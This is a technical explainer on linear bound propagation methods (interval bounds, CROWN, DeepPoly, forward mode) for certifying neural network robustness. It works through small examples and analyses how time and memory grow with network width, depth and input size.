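# Memory and time cost of linear bound propagation as networks and inputs grow

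## Bounding a network's output with intervals and with linear functions

Linear bound propagation is a family of methods for proving limits on what a neural network can output when its input changes slightly. An image classifier, for example, computes a score for each class from an image's pixel values and picks the class with the highest score as the label. Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can switch the label even when a person sees no difference. Linear bound propagation can prove, for a given image and size of change, that no such change will switch the label. The proof takes more time and memory than running the network once, and in the method's full form the difference grows quickly with network size.

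Every guarantee of this kind covers a set of inputs called the perturbation set, usually all inputs within distance ε of a given one. Distance is most often measured in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each pixel change by at most ε independently of the others, so the set is a box around the original image. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) also covers a perturbation set for text, in which an adversary may replace up to six words of a sentence with synonyms.

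A certified bound is a number that the output provably does not pass for any input in the perturbation set. For a classifier, the useful outputs to bound are the margins, which are the correct class's score minus each other class's score. If the certified lower bound on every margin is above zero, no input in the set changes the predicted label.

Testing cannot establish this, because there are too many inputs to check. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that allowing only two values per pixel gives 2^784 images. A search for a bad input can also miss one that exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran a standard gradient-based attack on a small convolutional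 network, with 200 steps and ten random restarts. The network still labelled the worst image the attack found as an eight, but an exhaustive search found another image in the same perturbation set that the network labelled as a two.

Computing the exact bound is intractable for all but very small networks. Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, x). An exact solver has two cases to consider for each neuron whose input could be positive or negative, so k such neurons give up to 2^k combinations. Finding the smallest input change that changes the label a ReLU network assigns is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, can take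 several hours on one input to a network of 300 neurons.

Most scalable verifiers therefore relax the problem by replacing the set of values the network can reach with a larger set that is easier to describe, then bounding the output over that larger set. The bound is always valid but may be loose. A positive lower bound on every margin proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the values that produce it may be ones the network cannot reach.

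### Interval bounds

The cheapest relaxation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries one lower and one upper number per neuron forward through the network. Take a linear layer that computes Wx + b, and suppose that its inputs lie between l and u. Gowal and colleagues write the rule in terms of the centre μ and the half-width r of each interval:

μ = (u + l)/2 and r = (u − l)/2

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

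l′ = μ′ − r′ and u′ = μ′ + r′

Here |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute value is necessary because a negative weight makes the output fall when the input rises, and an output changes most when every input moves in the direction that pushes the output the same way. Convolutions are linear, so the same rule covers them. A ReLU never decreases, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

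Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs two matrix products for each linear layer where an ordinary forward pass needs one, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Xu and colleagues measured roughly this overhead in training. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, training with IBP took 1.9 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary training and used 1.6 to 2.6 times as much memory.

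When the perturbation set is a box, IBP computes an exact interval for each neuron in the first layer. Its intervals for later layers are loose because it treats the neurons in a layer as if each could take any value in its interval regardless of the others, even though they all depend on the same inputs.

### Linear bounds and the relaxation of a ReLU

Linear bound propagation, which papers also call LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis), keeps that dependence. It looks for two linear functions of the input that enclose the output f(x) everywhere in the perturbation set:

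a·x + b ≤ f(x) ≤ a′·x + b′

These functions give the worst case in closed form. On a box of radius ε around x₀, the largest value of a′·x + b′ is its value at x₀ plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in a′.

Linear layers cause no error here, since a linear function of a linear function is again linear. Only the activations need an approximation, and how much they need depends on the limits l and u of the number that enters each ReLU:

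- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged on the whole interval, so it equals the line y = x.
- If u ≤ 0, it outputs zero on the whole interval.
- If l < 0 < u, it bends inside the interval, and no single line matches it.

A neuron in either of the first two cases is stable, and the linear description of it is exact. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and a verifier has to relax it, with one line above the ReLU and one below:

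αx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins (l, 0) to (u, u). The ReLU is convex, so it lies on or below this line between l and u. The lower line, αx, is at most x for positive x and at most zero for negative x, so it never rises above the ReLU.

The two extreme choices, α = 0 and α = 1, both give valid lower lines, and keeping both would bound the neuron more tightly. Singh and colleagues keep only one because, if a later neuron adds up p unstable ReLUs with positive weights, two lower lines for each ReLU produce 2^p candidate lower bounds for the sum. They choose the slope that leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines, which is 1 when u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise. Some later methods tune the slopes by gradient steps.

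CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, extended linear bounds from ReLU to general activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid, and allowed the upper and lower lines to have different slopes. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published shortly afterwards, uses essentially the same ReLU relaxation but comes from program analysis and also accounts for floating-point rounding. The software library auto_LiRPA derives such bounds automatically for networks defined in PyTorch.

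A verifier needs l and u for a neuron before it can draw the relaxation's upper line, or even tell whether the neuron is stable. It therefore has to bound every neuron's pre-activation value, at every layer, before it can bound the output, and this accounts for much of the time and memory these methods use. These are the hidden-layer bounds, which papers also call pre-activation or intermediate bounds. They have to be valid, since a line drawn for too narrow an interval may cut through the ReLU, and tighter bounds bring the lines closer to the ReLU.

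IBP can bound the hidden neurons with little computation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest and tightest alternative, which is to treat each hidden neuron in turn as the output and compute linear bounds for it. The computation this requires grows with the cube of the layer width.

### A network with two inputs

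A small example, taken from the first layers of a network that Singh and colleagues use to explain DeepPoly, shows the difference between the two kinds of bound. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let

y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂)

The true maximum of z is 2. When y₁ and y₂ are both positive, z equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one of them is positive, z equals that one, which is also at most 2.

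IBP puts y₁ and y₂ in [−2, 2], each ReLU output in [0, 2], and z in [0, 4]. But z can't reach 4, because y₁ and y₂ would both have to equal 2, which requires x₂ = 1 for y₁ and x₂ = −1 for y₂. The bound is loose because the intervals don't capture that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same x₁ and x₂.

For the linear bound, both ReLUs are unstable with l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is y/2 + 1. Adding the two lines and then substituting the definitions of y₁ and y₂ gives

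z ≤ y₁/2 + y₂/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. The remaining error comes from the relaxation. For instance, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, y₁ and y₂ both equal 1, and each upper line equals 1.5 where the ReLU gives 1.

In the same example, the bound on z depends heavily on the hidden-layer bounds. If a cruder method had placed y₁ and y₂ in [−4, 4], the upper line would have been y/2 + 2 and the bound on z would have been 5, which is looser than IBP's bound of 4.

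The linear lower bound on z depends on the slope. Slope 0 gives 0, which is exact. Slope 1 gives y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which can fall to −2. Both slopes leave the same area between the bounds here because u = −l. DeepPoly breaks this tie by using slope 0, while the original CROWN uses slope 1.

| Method | Lower bound on z | Upper bound on z |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | 2 |
| Intervals | 0 | 4 |
| Linear, lower slope 0 | 0 | 3 |
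| Linear, lower slope 1 | −2 | 3 |

Whether linear bounds are tighter than intervals depends on the choice of slope, and Xu and colleagues note that a slope of 0 guarantees that they are. In their worked example of a network with two hidden layers, intervals give an output range of [−56, 32] and linear bounds give [−42, 24.3].

Such a difference matters if it decides whether a proof succeeds. The complete network of Singh and colleagues has another hidden layer and two outputs, which the analysis bounds to [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so they alone do not show that the first output always exceeds the second. Bounding the first output minus the second as a single quantity, again by substituting back to x₁ and x₂, gives a range of [1, 4], which is entirely positive and so completes the proof.

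### Verifying a finished network and training one

People use these bounds in two ways. In verification, the network is already trained and its weights stay fixed. The verifier computes bounds for each input of interest, and a slow answer is often acceptable. Zhang and colleagues reported that CROWN could certify an input to a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. A user who needs a tighter answer can use more computation. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes on each test image, and Li and colleagues describe splitting the perturbation set into tens of thousands of pieces and bounding them in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

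Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For robustness, the relevant quantity is the worst loss over the perturbation set. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two approaches to reducing it. Adversarial training runs an attack and trains on the input it finds, but the loss at that input is only a lower bound on the worst loss, so reducing it doesn't guarantee any limit on the worst loss. Certified training computes the loss from certified lower bounds on the margins. Because the usual classification loss falls as the margins grow, this gives an upper bound on the worst loss, and reducing that bound limits the worst loss too.

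A loose bound can be good enough for this purpose, because the network adapts to the bound during training. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3. IBP then failed to certify 10.68% of the test images, while CROWN, which usually gives much tighter bounds, failed to certify 65.26%. This result is little evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way, for which IBP bounds are often too loose to prove anything.

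Computing time matters far more in training than in verification, because the weights change at every step and the training program has to compute the bounds again for every image in every batch. At a minute per image, a single pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, would take one core about five weeks, and training takes many passes.

Memory is the other constraint. A verifier can discard the numbers for one layer once it has moved on to the next, but training has to differentiate the bound with respect to the weights, so it normally stores all the intermediate results of the bound computation until the gradient computation has used them. IBP adds two numbers per neuron to what is stored, while linear bounds add whole matrices of coefficients. Zhang and colleagues write that training with linear relaxations could be hundreds of times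 slower than ordinary training, depending on the architecture.

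## How a backward bound pass works and why full CROWN grows with the cube of width

A backward bound pass computes these coefficients. It starts with a bound on chosen neurons in terms of the previous layer, then rewrites that bound one layer at a time until it depends only on the input. The two-input example did this on a small scale, substituting y₁ and y₂ for z, and then x₁ and x₂ for y₁ and y₂.

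A program does this for many neurons at once by using a coefficient matrix A, which has one row for each neuron being bounded and one column for each neuron in the layer the pass has reached. A vector d holds one constant per row. The number of rows stays the same throughout the pass, while the number of columns changes from layer to layer. Computing and storing these matrices takes most of the time and memory in linear bound propagation, so both depend mainly on the size of the matrices.

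### The steps of one pass

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a company prove a model is robust without revealing its weights. The proof has to cover every operation in the bound computation, so the paper gives the backward pass in full.

Let z_k stand for the values that enter the activations of layer k, and h_k for the values that leave them. Then z_k = W_k h_{k−1} + b_k, and h₀ is the input x. To find upper bounds on the neurons of layer k, the program maintains an A and a d that satisfy one of two inequalities for every input in the perturbation set:

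z_k ≤ A h_j + d  or  z_k ≤ A z_j + d

Here j is the layer that the pass has reached. The pass goes as follows.

1. **Start.** The identity matrix expresses the fact that z_k equals itself. Multiplying it by the layer's weights gives A = W_k and d = b_k, which is a bound in terms of h_{k−1}.
2. **Activation step.** The program replaces each activation in h_j with one of its two relaxation lines. A positive coefficient needs the upper line. A negative coefficient needs the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. Each coefficient is then multiplied by the slope of its line, and the coefficient times the line's intercept goes into d.
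3. **Linear step.** Substituting z_j = W_j h_{j−1} + b_j adds A b_j to d and turns A into A W_j.
4. **Worst case.** The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until A multiplies the input itself. The closed-form worst case over the perturbation set then gives the upper bound for each row.

With A₊ for the positive entries of A and A₋ for the negative ones, the activation step is

d ← d + A₊ t_U + A₋ t_L

A ← A₊ diag(s_U) + A₋ diag(s_L)

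where s_U and t_U hold the slopes and intercepts of the upper lines, and s_L and t_L those of the lower lines. For an unstable ReLU, these come from the two lines given earlier, so the upper slope is u/(u − l) and the lower slope is α. For a stable ReLU, the two lines coincide.

Computing lower bounds takes the same steps with the two lines exchanged. The coefficients usually differ, so the program stores a second matrix for them.

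To bound the margins at the output layer, the pass starts from a margin matrix C instead of the identity. Each row of C has a 1 in the column of the correct class and a −1 in the column of one other class, so C times the scores gives the margins. A classifier with ten classes needs nine rows. Robustness depends only on lower bounds on the margins, so the pass doesn't need a second matrix for upper bounds.

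The bound stays valid because each step either substitutes an exact equation or replaces a term with something at least as large. Xu and colleagues prove this for any network whose operations form a graph without cycles. These include networks in which one layer feeds several others, such as residual networks, where a shortcut carries a layer's output past the next few layers. For such a layer, the program adds up the coefficients from every layer that uses its output. It processes the layer only after it has all of them, so it processes each layer once per pass.

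### The two-input example in matrix form

In the earlier example, z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), and the weight matrix that produces y₁ and y₂ from the inputs has the rows [1, 1] and [1, −1]. Both ReLUs have limits −2 and 2, so each upper line has slope 0.5 and intercept 1. The pass for the upper bound on z has a single row:

| Stage | Coefficients | What they multiply | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [1, 1] | ReLU(y₁), ReLU(y₂) | 0 |
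| After the activation step | [0.5, 0.5] | y₁, y₂ | 2 |
| After the linear step | [1, 0] | x₁, x₂ | 2 |

The largest value of x₁ + 2 on the box is 3, as before. The x₂ terms cancel in the linear step, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

Suppose the program also needs an upper bound on ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂). It adds a second row, [1, −1], to the starting matrix. Because ReLU(y₂) has a negative coefficient, the program replaces it with its lower line. With slope 0 for that line, the row becomes [0.5, 0] with constant 1. The linear step turns the row into [0.5, 0.5], and the worst case is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. This bound is exact, because x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 0.

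Because the two rows used different lines for the same ReLU, a program can't merge the relaxation into the weights once and reuse the result for every neuron. It has to choose the line separately for each entry of A, and each extra row adds work.

DeepPoly also computes a candidate bound at each layer on the way back, by inserting the limits it already has for that layer's neurons, and keeps the smallest candidate (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*). In the example, the candidates are 4 at the ReLU outputs, 4 at y₁ and y₂, and 3 at the input. A candidate needs only one multiplication per entry of A, much less work than the matrix product in the linear step.

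### The cost of a pass when the hidden-layer bounds are available

The activation step needs l and u for every hidden neuron. Suppose for now that some other method has supplied them.

In a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons each, an ordinary forward pass multiplies a vector of n values by an n × n weight matrix at each layer. This takes n² multiplications per layer, so the time for the whole network, r, is proportional to Ln². A backward bound pass multiplies each row of A, also a vector of n values, by an n × n matrix at each layer. The activation step adds only about n multiplications per row and layer, so one row takes about as long as one forward pass.

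If the pass bounds D_y outputs, A has D_y rows and the time is

O(D_y r)

O(·) omits constant factors, such as the factor of two for carrying both lower and upper bounds. The formula also holds for convolutional networks, because a transposed convolution can carry a row back through a convolution. Gradient computations use the same operation, which takes about as much computation as the forward convolution.

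For a classifier with ten classes, the nine margins therefore cost about as much as nine gradient passes. In their 2026 tutorial on alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues call the runtime of bound propagation "comparable to a standard backward gradient pass". This is accurate for the case their algorithm covers, where the function has one output and the program already has the hidden-layer bounds. A then has a single row, like the row of derivatives in a gradient computation for a scalar loss.

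A backward bound pass is almost the same computation as a gradient pass. Both multiply by the weights and then scale each entry. The gradient pass scales by the derivative of the ReLU at one input, which is 0 or 1, while the bound pass scales by the slope of a relaxation line. If every ReLU is stable, the slopes equal the derivatives, and the row that reaches the input is the gradient. The difference in time and memory comes from the number of rows and the need for hidden-layer bounds.

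### Why full CROWN takes so much longer

Full CROWN obtains the hidden-layer bounds from backward bound passes too. It treats each hidden neuron as an output in turn, and it works forward through the layers because the pass for layer k needs the limits of all the layers before it:

- The neurons of layer 1 are linear functions of the input, so the worst-case formula bounds them directly.
- The pass for layer 2 uses the limits of layer 1 to relax its ReLUs, then goes back to the input.
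- The pass for layer 3 uses the limits of layers 1 and 2, and so on up to the output.

Each layer's limits stay in memory, so the program bounds each layer only once. Even so, every neuron in the network takes one row in some pass, and each row costs up to one forward pass. With N neurons to bound, the total time is

O(N r)

In a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons, N is about Ln and r is proportional to Ln². Multiplying them gives

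O(L²n³)

The same result follows from counting matrix products. The pass for hidden layer k starts with an n × n matrix and multiplies it by k − 1 n × n weight matrices in turn. A standard product of two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. Summing k − 1 over the L − 1 hidden layers gives (L − 1)(L − 2)/2 products, which grows with L².

Three papers derive this figure. Zhong and colleagues obtain it from the algorithm's two nested loops, one forward over layers and one backward within each layer. Müller and colleagues derive it for DeepPoly, whose ReLU steps take only quadratic time. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues treated the output separately from the hidden layers and obtained O(Ln²(Ln + n_L)), where n_L is the number of outputs. A forward pass takes O(Ln²) time, so computing the bounds takes longer by a factor of about Ln + n_L.

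For a network with six layers of 500 neurons, Ln is 3,000, so full CROWN takes on the order of as much computation as 3,000 forward passes for each input. A direct count gives roughly 1,700. The five hidden layers need 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 matrix products for the upper bounds and another 10 for the lower bounds, or 2.5 billion multiplications in total, while a forward pass needs 1.5 million. With ten outputs, the final pass to the output makes up only about 1% of the total, and the hidden-layer bounds make up the rest.

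Doubling the width or the depth has these effects:

| Change | Forward pass | Full CROWN | One coefficient matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the width n | 4 times the time | 8 times the time | 4 times the memory |
| Double the depth L | 2 times the time | 4 times the time | The same memory |

Cubic growth in width applies to fully connected layers. In a convolutional network, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, so r is much smaller than Ln² and O(N r) is the more useful formula. Width still has a similar effect, because doubling the number of channels in every layer doubles N and multiplies r by about four, so N r again grows by a factor of about eight.

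In small networks, CROWN's running time grows more slowly than the cube of the width. On one processor core, Zhong and colleagues measured 0.22 seconds for a three-layer network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer and 0.44 seconds for a four-layer one. The extra layer raises the number of large matrix products from one to three for each kind of bound, but the time only doubled. With 20 neurons per hidden layer, CROWN took well under a thousandth of a second. Going from 20 to 1,024 neurons therefore multiplied the time by roughly a thousand, while the cube of the ratio is about 134,000. In the narrow networks, most of the multiplications involve the input's 784 pixels, a number that does not change with the width. The n³ term dominates only when the hidden layers are wide compared with the input.

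In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) timed three ways of bounding the outputs of an MNIST classifier on a single GPU. Interval bounds took 0.006 seconds per image. Using those intervals for the hidden layers and adding one backward pass for the output took 0.011 seconds. Full CROWN, which runs many backward passes, took 0.25 seconds, about 23 times as long as the single-pass method.

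By the time the program reaches layer k, it already has linear bounds on layer k − 1 in terms of the input. Lyu and colleagues propose reusing those bounds instead of going all the way back to the input, which makes the number of steps grow with L rather than L². The resulting bounds are looser because this shortcut loses cancellations between neurons.

For example, suppose two neurons p and q both equal ReLU(y₁) from the two-input example, and we want to bound p − q, which is always 0. A full backward pass adds the coefficients of ReLU(y₁) before relaxing it, gets 1 − 1 = 0, and so finds the exact bound. The shortcut has already relaxed p and q separately, so it subtracts the lower line of q from the upper line of p. With a lower slope of 0, this gives y₁/2 + 1, which can be as large as 2.

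### The memory for one image

A verifier doesn't need to keep earlier coefficient matrices, so its peak memory depends on the largest one. The passes of full CROWN connect every layer with every earlier one, so Lyu and colleagues give the peak as the largest product n_k n_v of the widths of any two layers k and v. When all layers have n neurons, this is n².

In image networks, n can be very large. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, the resolution of a CIFAR-10 image, has 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 neurons. The matrix between two such layers has 65,536² entries, or about 4.3 billion. Storing every entry at the usual 32-bit precision, or four bytes each, takes 17.2 GB. Keeping one matrix for lower bounds and one for upper bounds takes 34.4 GB.

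This is the memory for a single image. The relaxation slopes depend on the limits l and u, which differ between images, so each image in a batch needs its own matrices. The values of one such layer in an ordinary forward pass take only 0.26 MB per image, and interval bounds take twice that. A convolution with 3 × 3 filters between two layers of 64 channels has only 36,864 weights because it applies the same filters at every position, while the coefficient matrix has separate entries for every pair of positions.

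A program can reduce peak memory by bounding the neurons of a layer in groups, since no row of A depends on another. With groups of 1,000 rows, the matrix in the example shrinks from 17.2 GB to 0.26 GB, but the program must run 66 passes one after another. The total number of multiplications stays the same. In convolutional networks, a program can reduce memory further by not storing the many entries of A that are zero.

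### Early reports of running out of memory

Researchers ran into this limit soon after they moved from small fully connected networks to convolutional ones. According to Lyu and colleagues, earlier work had tested CROWN only on networks with at most several thousand neurons in each hidden layer. When they applied CROWN to a small four-layer convolutional network, one CIFAR-10 image needed more than 12 GB of memory. Full CROWN did not fit on their 12 GB GPU for a larger network that was common in certified training research at the time. On a processor with more memory, it took about half an hour per image. At that rate, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take about seven months.

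Müller and colleagues reported the same obstacle in the same year. A DeepPoly or CROWN analysis is easy to write in PyTorch or TensorFlow, the standard deep learning libraries, because the linear step is an ordinary matrix product. But the group found that such implementations ran out of memory on medium-sized test networks of about 170,000 neurons. They attributed this to the libraries' inability to exploit the pattern of zeros in A, and wrote their own GPU code to do so.

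Both reports describe programs and hardware from 2021, so neither 12 GB nor 170,000 neurons is a fixed limit. The matrix grows with the square of the width, so the largest width that fits grows only with the square root of memory. A 12 GB GPU can hold one fully stored matrix between two layers of about 55,000 neurons each. An 80 GB GPU has 6.7 times the memory but can hold a matrix for layers only 2.6 times as wide, or about 141,000 neurons each.

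### What training adds

In training, the program has to keep the coefficient matrices for the gradient computation, as a single linear step, A′ = AW, shows. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to A′. The chain rule gives

gradient with respect to W = AᵀG

gradient with respect to A = GWᵀ

The first line contains A, so the program must keep A until the gradient computation reaches this step. The same is true for the activation steps, because the gradient with respect to a slope depends on the entries of A that the slope multiplied.

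Training with full CROWN also requires storing the matrices from every hidden-layer pass at once. The slope u/(u − l) depends on the limits l and u, which came from an earlier backward bound pass that used the same weights. The gradient computation therefore has to go back through that pass, and then through the passes that supplied its own limits. The number of matrices grows with L² and the size of each with n², so the memory for training grows with L²n², while the memory for verification grows only with n².

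For the network with six layers of 500 neurons, the pass for hidden layer k produces k coefficient matrices, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 in total, or 30 for lower and upper bounds together. Each matrix takes 1 MB, so one image needs about 30 MB and a batch of 256 images about 7.7 GB. Ordinary training of the same network stores about 12 KB of neuron values per image, or 3 MB for the batch. A network with four consecutive layers of 65,536 neurons would need six pairs of matrices just to connect those layers, which would take 206 GB for one image if the program stores every entry.

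Computing gradients also makes a training step take about three times as long as computing the bound alone, because each matrix product in the bound leads to two more in the gradient computation, one for each line above. A program can save memory by discarding some matrices and recomputing them when the gradient computation needs them, but this takes still more time. Bounding the neurons in groups saves less memory than in verification, because the matrices of every group have to stay in memory unless the program recomputes them.

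Zhang and colleagues measured part of this time and memory use on a small four-layer MNIST network. They trained it with the convex adversarial polytope, an earlier method that has a very similar bound pass to CROWN's and also bounds every hidden layer with backward passes. Training took 8 times as long and used 4 times as much memory as training with interval bounds for the hidden layers. The earlier method was already using random projections, an approximation that reduces its time and memory use. The gap was wider for larger networks.

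## Where the input dimension enters the cost

The time and memory that full CROWN needs depend mostly on the number of neurons, but also on D_x, the number of inputs that can change within the perturbation set. A fixed input acts as a constant, so a program can add its effect to the biases of the first layer. If every pixel of a colour image can change, D_x is the width times the height times three.

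In a backward bound pass, the input dimension D_x is the number of columns in the last coefficient matrix. A larger image also gives a convolutional network more hidden neurons, which raises the cost much faster than the extra columns do. If a program instead carries linear bounds forward from the input, it keeps D_x coefficients for every neuron.

### The last coefficient matrix

At four bytes per entry, 1,000 rows of this matrix take the following amounts of memory:

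| Input | D_x | Memory for 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 3.1 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 12.3 MB |
| 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 49 MB |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 602 MB |

Memory grows linearly with the input dimension, and the matrix for the output alone stays manageable. On 224 × 224 images, it takes up 5.4 MB for the nine margins of a ten-class classifier and about 600 MB for the 999 margins of a 1,000-class classifier.

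Full CROWN repeats the last step for every hidden layer after the first. The earlier count of 2.5 billion multiplications, for bounding five hidden layers of 500 neurons each, assumed an input of 500 values. With MNIST's 784 inputs the count is 3.1 billion, and with CIFAR-10's 3,072 it is 7.6 billion. CIFAR-10's input is 3.9 times as large as MNIST's, but the total is only 2.5 times as large because the products between hidden layers don't depend on the input size.

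### Larger images have more hidden neurons

The designer of a fully connected network chooses the hidden widths independently of the input size, but the hidden layers of a convolutional network grow with the image, because each filter produces one neuron for every position at which it is applied. Doubling the image's height and width gives every convolutional layer four times as many neurons. It adds no weights to these layers, because the filters don't change.

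When N and r are both four times as large, an ordinary forward pass takes four times as long. Full CROWN takes O(N r) time, so it takes about 16 times as long. A fully stored matrix between two hidden layers has four times as many rows and columns, so it needs 16 times the memory.

For the layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, the matrix to another layer of the same size took 17.2 GB. On a 64 × 64 grid, it takes 275 GB. The side of a 224 × 224 grid is seven times that of the 32 × 32 grid, so the matrix takes 7⁴ = 2,401 times as much memory as the first, or about 41 TB.

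Networks for large images usually shrink the grid early, but their layers are still very large. A common first layer for 224 × 224 images applies 64 filters at every second pixel in each direction, giving 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 neurons. A dense matrix from these neurons to the input has 802,816 × 150,528 entries, about 121 billion, and takes 483 GB of memory for one image.

Interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds for the first layer when the input set is a box, so a program doesn't need this matrix there. But a backward pass that bounds a later layer of the same size ends with a matrix of these dimensions, and along the way it produces an 802,816 × 802,816 matrix, which takes 2.6 TB. Most entries are zero in the early layers, since each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image. With 7 × 7 filters, the row for a first-layer neuron has 147 non-zero entries out of 150,528.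 The patches grow with depth, so storing only the non-zero entries saves less memory in later layers.

### Forward mode

Forward mode, the shortcut described earlier, computes linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the input and passes them on to the next layer, which avoids going back to the input for every layer. In the general version by Xu and colleagues, a program can bound an operation once it has linear bounds on everything that feeds into that operation.

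Suppose the values h that enter a linear layer satisfy

P x + e ≤ h ≤ Q x + g

for every x in the perturbation set. P and Q have one row per neuron and one column per perturbed input, and e and g are vectors of constants. The computation then goes as follows.

1. **Start.** The input equals itself, so P and Q are both the identity matrix, and e and g are zero.
2. **Linear step.** The sign of each weight in z = Wh + b decides which bound on h applies, as in a backward pass. With W₊ and W₋ for the positive and negative entries of W, the new upper bound has coefficients W₊Q + W₋P and constants W₊g + W₋e + b. Exchanging the roles of the two bounds gives the new lower bound.
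3. **Limits.** The worst case of each row over the perturbation set gives l and u for that neuron.
4. **Activation step.** The program uses l and u to choose the two relaxation lines. It multiplies each row of the upper bound by the slope of the upper line and adds the intercept, then does the same for the lower bound with the lower line.
5. **Repeat.** Steps 2 to 4 continue until the output.

In the linear step, the weights act on each column of P and Q just as they act on a vector of neuron values in an ordinary forward pass. With D_x columns, the total time is

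O(D_x r)

This already includes the hidden-layer bounds, which step 3 produces along the way. The formula does not include the number of outputs, because the program bounds every neuron in the last layer at once.

The drawback of forward mode is that its bounds are looser. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives the exact output range of a small network with two hidden layers as [−33, 18.89]. For the same network, intervals give [−56, 32] and linear bounds give [−42, 24.3]. Forward mode gives [−56, 24.3], so its lower bound is no better than the interval one.

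The loss comes from the second hidden layer. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of the first layer's ReLUs. The second layer computes v₁ = 4h₁ − 2h₂ and v₂ = 2h₁ + h₂, and the output is −2 ReLU(v₁) + ReLU(v₂). Since v₂ is never negative, its ReLU has no effect. The limits of v₁ are −36 and 28, so its upper line is 0.4375v₁ + 15.75, and the output is at least

−0.875v₁ + v₂ − 31.5

A backward pass substitutes the definitions of v₁ and v₂ before it relaxes the first layer, which gives −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ − 31.5. Since h₁ is at most 7 and h₂ is at least 0, the lower bound is −42. Forward mode first bounds v₁ and v₂ separately, with v₁ at most 28 and v₂ at least 0, and gets −24.5 − 31.5 = −56. This bound is looser because it treats h₁ as large in v₁ but as zero in v₂.

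### Adding one backward pass

The Forward+Backward hybrid recovers much of this loss at the output. It uses forward mode for the hidden-layer bounds and then runs one backward pass for the outputs. Together these take O((D_x + D_y) r) time. In the example, the hybrid gives −42, the same as full CROWN, because both methods compute the same bounds for the second hidden layer. In deeper networks, its hidden-layer bounds can be looser than full CROWN's.

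Xu and colleagues tested both methods on sentiment classifiers trained in the ordinary way, against an adversary who replaces words with synonyms. On a Transformer that classified 82.0% of the unmodified test sentences correctly, intervals certified only 0.6% against a single replacement, while forward mode certified 60.6% and the hybrid 65.0%. With up to six replacements, forward mode certified 35.0% and the hybrid 38.7%. On an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, neither method certified any sentences, so linear bounds from the input don't guarantee useful results on an ordinary network.

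### When forward mode takes less time

Forward mode takes less time than full CROWN whenever the input dimension D_x is well below the number of neurons, which is true of most image networks. A CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 65,536 neurons has 262,144 hidden neurons to bound but only 3,072 inputs. Forward mode stores a 0.8 GB matrix for each of these layers, while a matrix relating two of the layers takes 17.2 GB. But propagating 3,072 columns still takes as much work per image as thousands of forward passes. If the hidden-layer bounds come from interval propagation, a backward pass for the margins needs only nine rows.

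On images, forward mode also scales as badly as full CROWN when every pixel may change, because D_x and r both grow with the image. The table gives the effect of doubling the image side in a convolutional network with the same layers and filters:

| Computation | Time or memory after doubling the side |
|---|---|
| Ordinary forward pass | 4 times the time |
| Backward pass for a fixed number of outputs, hidden-layer bounds given | 4 times the time |
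| Full CROWN | 16 times the time |
| Forward mode, every pixel perturbed | 16 times the time |
| Forward mode, fixed number of perturbed inputs | 4 times the time |
| Fully stored matrix from a hidden layer to the input or to another hidden layer | 16 times the memory |

Forward mode is therefore most useful when few inputs are perturbed, especially if there are many outputs. A generative model that turns a handful of numbers into an image fits this description, as do many controllers, which take a few measurements such as position and speed.

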